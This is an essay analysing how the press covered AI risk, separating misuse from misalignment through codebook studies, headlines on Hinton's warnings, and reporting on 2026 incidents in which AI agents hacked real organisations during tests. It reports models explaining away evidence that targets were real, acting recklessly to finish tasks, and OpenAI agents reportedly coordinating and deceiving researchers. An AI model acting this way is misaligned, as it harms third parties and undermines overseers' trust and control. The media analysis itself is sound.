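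The misuse these sites reported was often political rather than criminal. Allaham and colleagues give examples such as the government trying to “make AI woke” and chatbots favouring left-leaning news outlets. Left-wing outlets worried that AI would promote far-right content. A reader of either would learn that political opponents might abuse AI, which is a kind of misuse, but not much about how misuse differs from misalignment.

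### Where misalignment goes in a codebook

A codebook is the set of rules coders use to sort texts. The rules are easiest to understand when applied to the two imagined break-ins, the criminal's and the one nobody wanted.

In the 27-country study, the criminal's break-in belongs under "criminal activities", part of the legal category. The other break-in has no obvious place. The researchers put misalignment under existential risk, which they define as the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilization, and a stolen password doesn't meet that definition. The break-in might fit under "performance" or under "safety", which covers danger to people's lives from “the malfunction or misuse of AI technologies” and so combines the two causes. Both belong to "system and operational risks", the third-largest group, with 14% of all harms. This was one of the groups the researchers dropped, because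 GPT-4o found only about half of its cases. As a result, misalignment appears in the published shares mainly as an existential risk.

The published instructions to GPT-4o also contain an error. The definition beside "existential threats" describes unequal access to AI, apparently copied from the entry above it. GPT-4o still found nearly all the existential cases, so presumably it either relied on the label or received instructions that differed from the published ones. The appendix to the six-country study reprints the same instructions where the MIT categories should be, so outsiders can't check what wording GPT-4o received in that study.

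The MIT scheme looks better suited to separating misuse from misalignment, but its categories are too broad to do so fully. It has a category for malicious actors, and the first entry under system safety is misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's. But system safety also includes unreliable systems, systems nobody can interpret, and the welfare and rights of AI. Its entry on dangerous capabilities covers mass harm whether criminals or misaligned systems cause it. Allaham and colleagues report results only for whole categories, so the system safety total includes both left-wing American coverage of ChatGPT's lack of “a real moral compass” and right-wing coverage of extinction and loss of control.

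Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) came very close to measuring the distinction between misuse and misalignment in *An Alien in the Newsroom*. They built an index of "AI anxiety" from 1,682 headlines in ten European and American newspapers. GPT-4o answered four yes-or-no questions about each headline, including whether it showed AI as able to escape human control and whether it showed AI as dangerous because it "can be used to discriminate, kill, disinform, steal". The index recorded only whether a headline got at least one yes, so it does not show which of these risks the headline described.

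| Scheme | A criminal orders the break-in | Nobody wanted the break-in | What shares the second category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Criminal activities | No clear place; existential only if humanity is at stake | Extinction by any route, or malfunctions and outages |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Malicious actors and misuse | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable or opaque systems, AI rights |
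| Sanguinetti and Palomo | Negative scenario | Negative scenario | Misuse, dehumanization, obsolescence |

Zai and colleagues likewise merged AI as humanity's downfall with AI beyond human control, although the second need not lead to the first.

These counts don't measure coverage of misalignment. In one study, existential risk appeared in 6.7% of North American articles about harm. In the other, system safety appeared in 20.1% of American articles about harm. Both studies had the same researchers, used the same software and covered the same period, so much of the gap must come from how each study defined its categories.

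The counts also can't show whether an article separates misuse from misalignment. GPT-4o gave each harm only one label, based on a single sentence. If that sentence mentions only that AI could cause large cyberattacks, a reader can't tell who, if anyone, would intend them. An article that carefully contrasts misuse with misalignment and an article that confuses them would both add one to each category. To tell such articles apart, coders would have to read them in full and note whether each identifies who, if anyone, intended the harm. The MIT repository sorts risks by cause as well as by subject, but Allaham and colleagues used only the subjects.

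### Does extinction crowd out other risks?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies technology journalism, believes the news has given far too much coverage to the risk of human extinction. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she cites TIME's June 2023 cover, which read “The end of humanity”, and an analysis of British headlines from early that year in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. The Reuters Institute's summary of her work says this kind of journalism diverts attention from present problems such as discrimination, inequality and environmental damage. Critics call an episode like this a technopanic, meaning public fear of a technology out of proportion to its dangers.

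News coverage gives little support to the charge that extinction stories crowd out present harms. Among articles about harm in the 27-country study, 13.6% mentioned privacy and 13.0% mentioned discrimination, each nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risk. Environmental damage does look neglected, at 1.9%, but jobs and politics got far more space than extinction. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the news dwells more on present, tangible harms than on the dangers that public figures emphasize. Whether extinction stories distract readers from those harms is a question for experiments.

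Reviews of the research don't show a panic either. According to the Reuters Institute, Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of AI coverage and found “largely positive evaluations and economic framing”. In the 2018 British study by Brennen and colleagues, nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. But most of this research predates ChatGPT, so it can't establish what coverage was like in 2023.

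The anxiety index covers ChatGPT's launch, since its headlines run from June 2022 to May 2023. Sanguinetti and Palomo found more positive headlines than negative ones both before and after the launch, although the negative share grew. Their index rose by 10.6% overall, but it fell by 6.8% in the five national newspapers and rose by 61.4% in the five regional ones. The regional rise is probably due in part to a change in which papers covered AI regularly. The Galician paper *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the lowest score of all ten, already did so before the launch, and others with higher scores started afterwards.

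I would not put much weight on the index. Its components are only loosely related, with a reliability score of 0.59 where researchers usually want at least 0.7. It also rates a headline as more anxious if it is easy to read or if AI is the grammatical subject, so "AI agents break into company" would score as anxious even if it accurately described what happened.

A narrower version of Weiss-Blatt's case could still be true. Both studies by Allaham and colleagues average over almost three years, which could hide a surge in the middle of 2023, and neither reports whether coverage of other risks fell when coverage of extinction rose. They also count a TIME cover as one article, regardless of how many people read it. Weiss-Blatt cites a Guardian journalist who said that a piece on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases. One journalist's comparison isn't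 enough to estimate readership, but if every article on existential risk drew five times as many readers as other articles about harm, 7% of the articles would get more than a quarter of the reading. The articles people read may well be more frightening, on average, than the articles newspapers print.

She also says that campaigners against advanced AI have moved from talking about extinction to talking about “catastrophic dual-use” and national security, which shifts their language from misalignment to misuse. If she is right, some of the coverage counted as misuse comes from people who mainly fear misalignment, and a fall in extinction stories wouldn't mean that these campaigners had lost influence.

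### "Even without a bad actor"

Ma's Fortune article of September 2026 shows that even a short news story can explain a lot. In the headline, a "Godfather of AI" describes how humanity could end "even without a bad actor". The text draws on an interview Hinton gave to the *Atlantic* and gives a mechanism.

Hinton imagines an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that people want less carbon dioxide so they can live in a better world, and that killing them is probably not what they meant. Hinton does not think this removes the danger. A system may also protect itself to finish its task, or take control from people “because that's the way to get stuff done”. Bengio also describes these instrumental goals. Hinton calls them subgoals and contrasts them with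 the nefarious goals that someone like Vladimir Putin could give an AI.

A reader who finishes the article can tell misuse from misalignment and roughly understand how misalignment might arise without anyone intending it. Hinton's proposed remedy, independent testing, also suits this problem. He says senators responded to a comparison with the US agency that checks drug safety, which examines a product regardless of who will use it. Few articles this short do as much, and this one includes both a famous scientist and an explanation of the risk.

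The headline is less carefully worded than the text because it keeps the phrase about AI that may "want to get rid of people" but leaves out the part about carbon dioxide. People who read only the headline therefore see a motive without a mechanism. Weiss-Blatt advises journalists not to write that AI "wants" things, for roughly this reason. Bengio uses similar words but tells readers they are shorthand, and a headline has no room for that explanation.

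Hinton also cites the Hugging Face breach. A reader could easily take it as support for the whole argument, although it is much better evidence of misalignment than of a path to extinction.

### Headlines about models that "hacked"

The breach of Hugging Face prompted other developers to check their own tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had set the models to attack a fictional target and told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing company had left them with access. Anthropic called the incidents “closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure” (a harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test) and said that no model had deliberately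 tried to escape.

This wasn't misuse, because nobody had ordered the models to attack a real company. But they did have orders to attack something, so this is a less clear case of misalignment than an agent that starts hacking unprompted.

An Associated Press report on Anthropic's announcement ran under two quite different headlines. ABC News used *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), which states the event and the setting. Fortune used *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Both versions opened with the same sentence, so the cage metaphor seems to have come from whoever wrote Fortune's headline. Within the hour, Fortune published its own report under a plain headline, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026).

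According to Anthropic, "broke out" was wrong because the way out was already open. Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) repeated the error and called the attacks "self-directed". That description is partly right, since the models chose those targets themselves, but people had told them to attack.

Other outlets reported the cause well. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explained the misunderstanding near the top. Aaj News' *Anthropic's AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's mistake with the OpenAI incident, in which the agent had found its own way onto the internet. Semafor kept the metaphor but corrected it, writing that someone had essentially left the cage open. The same item then warned that “bad actors” could strip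 the safeguards from freely available models. That danger is real, but it is misuse, and the item presents it as a lesson from two incidents that involved no bad actor.

In August, Meta disclosed a similar case, and "rogue" became the usual word. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* added Meta to the companies “with AI agents going rogue”, then reported Meta's explanation that the testing company had misconfigured the test. WDBO's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* described both the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic cases as models “going beyond humans' instructions”. A headline about a later Google case, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) on his blog, called it the “First Known Breakout by Google's AI”.

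"Rogue" can mean that a system has goals of its own, that it pursues its assigned task recklessly, or only that it ended up somewhere it shouldn't have been. The word also leads readers to assume that details of one case apply to others. According to Hinton, OpenAI's agents worked together and deceived the researchers, but Anthropic found no coordination or concealment in its own cases. Someone who read about a series of rogue AIs would reasonably assume that they had all conspired.

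Anthropic later changed its explanation of the incidents, which complicates the apparent contrast between careful reporters and careless headline writers. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an in-depth analysis of the incidents, and TechSpot reported the company's admissions that its operational security had failed and that its models were not “perfectly aligned”. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and said the company should not have relied so heavily in July on the models' stated beliefs.

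Anthropic now described two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. The evidence was worst for the model Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of its record with stronger hints that the targets were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the hints were unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

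Reporters who accurately relayed the July explanation had therefore given an account that was too favourable to the models. Headlines about a breakout were still wrong on that point, but they were closer to the truth in suggesting that the models' behaviour was part of the problem. A developer knows the most about such an incident but also has an interest in blaming the test. The September version deserves more trust, partly because it goes against that interest. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate. Journalists should attribute the first explanation to the company and return to the story when the investigation is done.

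The case also shows that misuse and misalignment are easier to separate by cause than by remedy. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, so that it could measure what the models could do. It found that one of these safeguards against misuse would have blocked the three incidents it had analysed in depth. News reports can therefore usefully mention that the safeguards were off, provided they don't suggest that a criminal was involved.

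First explanations can also end up in the databases that researchers use. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws on news reports. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, classified the Anthropic cases as a malfunction due to misconfigured tests. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) attributed the Meta case to the “use and malfunction” of an AI system. A researcher who counted incidents by these labels would find malfunctions and no misalignment, although the developer of one set of models has since diagnosed misalignment.

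## How particular warnings were reported: close readings from 2023 to 2026

Counting can show how many articles mention extinction, but not how journalists treat the idea. That requires reading whole articles and noting who speaks first and what the writer explains or takes for granted. Close reading can reveal a headline that misstates its story, or a warning that loses its qualifications as it passes from one outlet to the next, both of which the counting schemes discussed so far would miss.

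The weakness of close reading is that the analyst chooses the texts. Someone who expects alarmism can find five alarmist articles in almost any month, and close reading has no statistic like kappa to reveal a biased selection. Asking the same questions of every article helps a little: who leads the headline, what mechanism the article gives for the harm, who disagrees, and what remedy it names. Even then, a dozen articles can show only some of the ways journalists tell such a story, not how common each is.

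### Famous warners before Hinton

British newspapers were reporting AI's dangers through famous people long before Hinton became one of them. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, surveyed about 200 articles from 2007 to June 2023 that matched her search for "existential risk" and AI. Her history largely traces which people the articles featured. The futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in 2007 but not afterwards, while the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom appeared over a much longer period. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, became a regular after he helped to found a Cambridge centre on existential risk in 2012, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. Stephen Hawking was prominent from 2014 and Elon Musk from 2015, and Hinton first appeared in 2023.

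Journalists already knew how to write stories about famous people warning of AI, but Hinton was a stronger messenger than Hawking, Rees or Musk because he had helped to build the technology he was warning about. The other three were famous for other work, such as cosmology or electric cars.

Some of the earlier warnings explained the danger well. Hawking said in 2015 that the real risk was competence, not malice, because a very capable system would achieve its goals even if they conflicted with ours. The same year, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt observed that a system, like the Ebola virus, could wreak havoc without being capable of reflection. Yet Nerlich writes that when she started drafting her survey, she had heard of alignment only in connection with car tyres. She is only one reader, but she studies public debate about science and is unusually attentive to it.

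Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examined the British press in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Her search found 423 articles, of which 196 were relevant, and most of those mentioned the existential threat from AI only in passing. She analysed five articles in detail, looking first at their vocabulary and grammar, then at who wrote them and whom they quoted, and finally at the social interests behind them.

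None of the five articles devoted much space to how AI might cause extinction. Typically the writer quoted somebody influential on the danger, then moved on to a subject such as competition with China or the Scottish economy. The people quoted most often included Musk, Hinton and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Most articles treated company heads and academics as a single group of "experts", and only one really questioned their motives. Horváthová found no women among the sources, nobody from outside the rich countries of the global north, and few specialists from outside computing, industry and government. One of the few women mentioned appeared because somebody had misused her picture.

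Horváthová describes her politics as left-wing and says she took up the subject because she had noticed the news dwelling on distant apocalypses. Saying so helps readers allow for her bias, but her conclusion that the British press sensationalizes existential risk is too broad to draw from five articles, and two of them fit it badly. One is a Guardian opinion piece that rejects the idea of an apocalypse outright, and the other is a Times essay by Shadbolt and a fellow Oxford professor, John Tasioulas, who argue that humans are still in control. Her finding that most articles mention the danger only in passing is better supported, because it draws on all 196.

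She also blurs the distinction that matters most for alignment, between misuse and misalignment, so journalists are evidently not the only ones who confuse the two. She writes that a report in the Independent reflects experts' concern about the “potential misuse of AI”, and in the next sentence that the concern is about technology escaping human control. Her definition of existential risk covers autonomous weapons as well as AI takeover.

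João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen read the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less cheerleading than critics of AI journalism had led them to expect. They repeatedly found “open-ended technological inevitability”, the assumption that AI's impact is unavoidable but its direction is uncertain. All three papers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

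Magalhães argues that presenting AI as inevitable served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want radical resistance to it. A study of texts can't establish whether it did serve the companies, because that depends on how readers responded. But the pattern is worth looking for in stories about famous scientists' warnings, because readers who are told that something is coming anyway can do little except brace themselves.

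### May 2023: a departure and one sentence

When Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, the press could report an event as well as an opinion. CBS News led with the man, using the phrase "Godfather of artificial intelligence" in its headline. Leaving a job is good evidence that someone means what he says, though not that he is right. Shadbolt and Tasioulas, who disagreed with Hinton, also cited his resignation in their essay on why there was no need to panic.

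On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its statement on extinction. Hundreds of executives and academics signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The single sentence calls for the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a “global priority”, along with nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to whole societies. It does not explain how AI could cause extinction or propose a specific remedy, which presumably made it easier for so many different people to sign.

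The Independent ran the headline "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". The signatories hadn't claimed that. They had called for both risks to be priorities, which doesn't imply that the two are equally likely or equally bad. The report was 439 words long and, by Horváthová's account, relied on well-known names such as Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. It presented regulation, in general terms, as the remedy.

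Readers who wanted to know how AI might do such damage could turn to BBC News, which summarized four possibilities from the Center for AI Safety. Nerlich reproduces them:

- people could turn AI into a weapon, for example by using drug-discovery tools to make chemical weapons;
- AI-generated misinformation could destabilize society;
- control of AI could end up in very few hands, which would help oppressive governments;
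- people could become dependent on AI, as in the film *Wall-E*.

None of these is misalignment, because none involves a system pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The first is plainly misuse. A reader could finish the list with several reasons to worry about AI and still not know that a system might adopt harmful subgoals without a bad actor, which is the danger Hinton now stresses.

The Daily Mail had done better on this point two months earlier, in an article Horváthová criticizes for words such as "sinister" and "monstrous". The article included Bostrom's thought experiment about a system that is told to make paperclips and harms people because it pursues the task without limit. It had more room, at almost five times the length of the Independent's piece, but it shows that lurid language and an explanation of misalignment can appear together.

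A *Financial Times* article that April went further, naming alignment and defining it as the effort to give powerful systems goals that match human values. But its example was GPT-4 refusing to tell users how to harm themselves or how to get bigoted language past Twitter's filters. Refusals count as alignment on some definitions, but they are safeguards against what a user asks for. A reader who remembered only the example would think alignment means training a chatbot to refuse requests.

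Disagreement also appeared in the press that month, mostly in separate articles. In the Guardian piece, published two weeks before the statement, the novelist Stephen Marche called the talk of extinction silly, a distraction, and a form of advertising for technology companies. Someone who read only the Independent's report would not have seen this argument, and Marche's readers had little chance to see a signatory answer it.

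### "Gambling with our lives"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on how to train models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were “racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives”. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

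Coxon was not a celebrity, so the headlines identified him by his employer. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, is typical. Naming the employer helps readers understand how Coxon could know about the subject and whom he was criticizing. An Associated Press report from the next day ran in Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and its headline also mentioned what he saw “in 3 years of working at the lab”. The article itself correctly divided those years between two companies, but the headline makes it look as if Coxon had spent all three at Anthropic.

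The coverage explained very well why companies keep building something their own staff fear. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) made clear that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Stanciuc reasonably describes the situation as a trap.

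But a race between companies explains only why they might release a dangerous system, not why the system would be dangerous. The Fortune report quotes Coxon's prediction that AI systems will soon be able to “hack anything” and acquire real power, and it refers to models “going rogue”, but it doesn't explain why they would use that power against anybody. Nolan came closer by quoting Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models. Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods to “nudge” them towards better behaviour, and that models had hacked into real companies without being asked to. A reader could learn from this how misuse differs from misalignment, but not how training produces the unwanted behaviour.

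Marks was one of two serving employees who backed Coxon. The other was Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Some writers gave him grander titles. Hopkins (2026), in the newsletter *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, called him Coxon's “Safety Chief” in the headline, and Stanciuc called him a “serving executive”. Neither title is as informative as his real one, which includes the subject he works on.

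By 10 September the coverage had shifted to more famous people. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) ran on Semafor under a photograph of Hinton captioned "Godfather of AI", but the first person Chivers introduces in the text is Paul Christiano, co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety. Christiano wrote of a “meaningful risk” of “catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term”. That is alarming, but it is not the same as extinction, because people could permanently lose control of AI and survive.

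The BBC asked Hinton whether he agreed with Hubinger that the chance was above 10%. He replied that “A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me”, and added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one. *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026), an account of the interview in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, includes both remarks. But the reporter introduces them by writing that Hinton had told the BBC there was “over a 10% probability” of extinction within ten years, which presents his cautious assent to Hubinger's figure as his own forecast. The headline is also about Hinton, although the news had begun with Coxon.

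Hinton was endorsing Hubinger's estimate, but readers who saw Hubinger's number one day and Hinton's the next could easily think that the two experts had arrived at it independently. Hinton had earlier given a range of 10% to 20% within a few decades, so he needed little persuading.

Nolan helped readers judge whether Hubinger's view was unusual by citing a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, which is far more useful for judging expert opinion than another famous name would be. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan called the 10% close to Hubinger's figure, but the article gave no time limit for the survey's estimate. Hubinger's applies to the next decade, and a 10% chance within ten years is much more frightening than a 10% chance at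 some point.

The AP report in Fortune did mention unnamed sceptics who think AI companies talk up the threat to make their products seem all-powerful, followed by Coxon's denial that his post was a "marketing stunt". The suspicion is more plausible for companies preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic and OpenAI both were, than for an employee who said he was leaving the industry. It also concerns motives rather than evidence. LeCun did dispute the evidence, arguing that the July breach was due to a bad sandbox, and his argument appeared that autumn in Forlini's separate article about him.

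### Senators and a bill

The AP report also included a proposed remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On 16 September he held a private briefing for senators of both parties. The announced speakers were Hinton, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) described Cotra as an investigator of the Hugging Face breach.

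Headlines about this event put the politician first. Curi's (2026) Axios headline was "Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm", and the left-leaning site Common Dreams also led with his name. So famous scientists don't always dominate the coverage, which centers on the senator when a senator runs the event.

Fame still affected which speakers got noticed. The summary accompanying Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026) mentions only one speaker, Hinton, as the Nobel laureate "who quit Google so he could warn" of existential risk. More than three years after he left, his departure had become part of his credentials. Cotra, who had investigated the breach, was probably better placed than Hinton to tell the senators what the agents had done.

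Cirrone's (2026) Fox Business article, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, refers to Tegmark in its headline as "MIT professor", which conveys prestige and an institution but no field. The headline's news is an unlikely political alliance between a left-wing senator and a right-wing media host. The article itself gives Tegmark's remedy, an "FDA for AI", named after the American agency that approves medicines. Hinton had made the same comparison, but Ma's headline did not present Hinton's argument about harm without a bad actor until ten days after the briefing.

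Sanders's bill followed on 23 September. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compared with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

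The Global News headline connects the ban to rogue agents, but the two are only loosely related. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence would not by itself have prevented the breach, though outside testing and better containment might have. A ban makes sense as a response to Coxon's and Hinton's larger fear that nobody will be able to control what comes next. The new department might deal with both problems, but the headline doesn't help readers distinguish them.

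Still, a bill like this brings into coverage the idea that a government can forbid superintelligence, which the stories of 2020 to 2023 often lacked, according to Magalhães and Smit. The voices Magalhães wanted to hear had reached the news in at least one way, through a senator with a famous scientist beside him.

### A Chernobyl without a reactor

In early November Hinton told the Guardian, “Either later this year or next year we’ll see Chernobyl”, and said that might be enough to make people pay attention. Outlets in several countries rewrote the interview within days.

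The headline of Madsen's (2026) *AI-godfather slår alarm*, in the Danish tabloid B.T., included "We will see Chernobyl." In Lithuania, 15min used the headline *„Mūsų laukia Černobylis“* ("Chernobyl awaits us"). *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προειδοποιεί* (2026), from the Greek outlet Newpost, described a "digital Chernobyl" as only a matter of time. Landymore (2026) covered the warning for the American site Futurism in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*.

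Landymore explains that Hinton was imagining an AI-powered attack on electricity generation that causes a “massive brownout” and takes down the financial system or power grids for a long time, not necessarily a nuclear accident. The Greek and American headlines hint at this, but someone who saw only the Danish or Lithuanian one might expect a reactor to explode. Even the American headline isn't quite faithful, since it puts "blackout" in quotation marks, while Landymore quotes Hinton as saying "brownout", which is a partial loss of power.

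Hinton also said that people could recover from such an event, and that he hoped it would make world leaders other than Donald Trump take notice. So he was predicting a serious disaster that might prevent a worse one. All four headlines mentioned the disaster but left out what he hoped it would lead to.

Comparing an AI disaster to Chernobyl obscures its cause. Chernobyl was an accident that happened during a safety test, so it is a fairly good analogy for the July breach, in which a test of AI agents got out of control. It is a poor analogy for an attack on a power grid, which someone may well have ordered. Landymore writes that AI systems might sabotage the energy supply “on their own or under the direction of nefarious actors”. Mentioning both possibilities is more accurate than choosing one. But the first is misalignment and the second is misuse, and the word "Chernobyl" suggests an accident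 in either case. Strengthening the grid would help against both, while catching the nefarious actors would not stop a system that acts on its own.

The prediction does have one merit as public reasoning, because readers can check at the end of 2027 whether anything like it has happened. By contrast, no single event short of extinction will settle whether 10% was the right number.

Kennedy's article about her Channel 4 interview with Hinton, published on 20 November, has both "Godfather" and "Chernobyl" in the headline. She opens with Anthropic's stock market flotation and the puzzle of why investors bought shares in a company that warns of human extinction. Much of the conversation with Hinton is about superintelligence. He thinks AI systems are close to being able to develop their own successors without human help, and Kennedy explains that superintelligence could follow quickly. She also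 describes AI developing its successors as "replicating itself", which is a slip, because copying a system is much easier than designing a better one.

Hinton then explains why a superintelligent system could harm us. "If it saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted", he says, it could easily get rid of us. This briefly states the argument about instrumental goals, so the audience does get a mechanism. But that mechanism leads to extinction, while the headline was about a Chernobyl, which Hinton told the Guardian we could recover from.

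Kennedy's article includes a disagreement about policy. Anthropic argues that it should press on because otherwise China may get there first. Hinton isn't convinced, and would rather slow everything down and put more effort into working out how people can share the planet with superintelligent AI. Kennedy writes that superintelligence seems "the inevitable outcome" if companies continue to race ahead. Magalhães and Smit found the same inevitability, but Kennedy makes it conditional on the race continuing, and Hinton's remedy depends on that condition.

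### What "godfather" asserts

In AI news, "godfather" means a founder of the field. Journalists have used it for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun together, and in June 2023 Nerlich introduced Hinton as "one of the many 'godfathers' of AI". By November 2026, the Danish, Greek and Lithuanian headlines used the singular instead of Hinton's name. The Danish headline kept the English word, and the other two translated it.

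The best case for the label is that it identifies real expertise quickly. A headline has no room to explain that a man shared the Turing Award for developing deep learning, and most readers wouldn't recognize either term. From the three words "Godfather of AI", they can correctly gather that he was there at the beginning and that the field owes him something. Kennedy bases the label on Hinton's pioneering work on neural networks, for which he won a Nobel Prize. Readers learn almost nothing about who is speaking from "experts warn".

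The label "the godfather of AI" accurately describes a scientist's past work, but headlines attach it to forecasts, such as whether an attack on a power grid will come this year or next. "Nobel laureate" has the same problem. Calling one scientist "the godfather" also gives readers no reason to suspect that LeCun, another godfather, disagrees.

Kinship words also suggest a story. Landymore begins by calling Hinton “one of the most disappointed parents of all time”, which recalls the story, much older than AI, of a creator who turns against his creation. This makes Hinton's regret the news. The technology site TechRadar used Hinton's name instead of "godfather" but still built its headline on his feelings. *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* adds that Hinton is “saying what we’ve all been thinking”. That may win readers' sympathy for him, but his regret isn't evidence about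 what an AI system will do.

More exact descriptions can be short. "Anthropic's alignment science lead" gives Hubinger's subject, seniority and employer in four words, so readers can weigh both his knowledge and his interests. "Neural-network pioneer who left Google" would give readers similar information about Hinton. Headline writers probably prefer "godfather" because it is more memorable.

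## What research on climate and vaccine reporting found about lone experts and false balance

In the autumn of 2026, news stories about Hinton's warnings mostly left LeCun's objections to other articles. Research on climate and vaccine reporting gives a reason to hesitate before correcting this by quoting both men every time. Journalists covering those subjects often gave two sides equal space when the experts were not equally divided. Researchers call this false balance, or “bothsidesism”, the term used in Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022). Experiments show that it can give readers a wrong idea of what scientists think.

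### Equal space in climate news

The best-known evidence comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004). The study searched four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, for news stories from 1988 to 2002 that mentioned "global warming". It excluded editorials and letters, whose writers are free to take sides, and sampled 636 of the remaining 3,543 stories at regular intervals.

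For each story, they recorded how it treated the causes of warming and the possible responses. They took the scientific view mainly from the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research. Many stories discussed only one of these subjects or neither, so the totals below are smaller than 636.

| Subject | Treatment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (340 stories) | Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 52.6% |
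| | Both views, with more stress on human causes | 35.3% |
| | Both views, with more stress on doubt | 6.2% |
| | Human causes only | 5.9% |
| Response (367 stories) | Roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent action | 78.2% |
| | Mostly cautious or voluntary action | 11.2% |
| | Mostly immediate or mandatory action | 10.6% |

A 1995 *Washington Post* story, for example, balanced the worries of the president of the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, with a quote from Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist at a London forecasting company. Corbyn expected the greenhouse theory to go down as “the biggest scientific gaffe of the century”. Readers could see that experts disagreed, but not that Corbyn was in a small minority.

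In 1988 and 1989, most stories stressed the human contribution to warming. Balance became the norm in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report, and remained so even as the scientific evidence grew stronger. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to politics, noting that a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople had become prominent and that government officials had replaced scientists as the newspapers' most-cited sources.

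In a draft plan leaked in 1998, oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups proposed recruiting scientists who doubted the danger of climate change and training them in public relations. They proposed to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A newsroom that always wants two sides is easy to exploit, because anyone who can supply a scientist for the other side has a good chance of getting into the story.

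The results on responses to warming are weaker evidence of bias. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, accepted that the press had a false-balance problem but rightly objected that the study confused what the science says with what ought to be done. Climate scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether a government should use mandatory limits also depends on costs and on what voters value. A story that quotes supporters of both mandatory and voluntary measures is ordinary political reporting, even if most climate scientists favour the mandatory ones.

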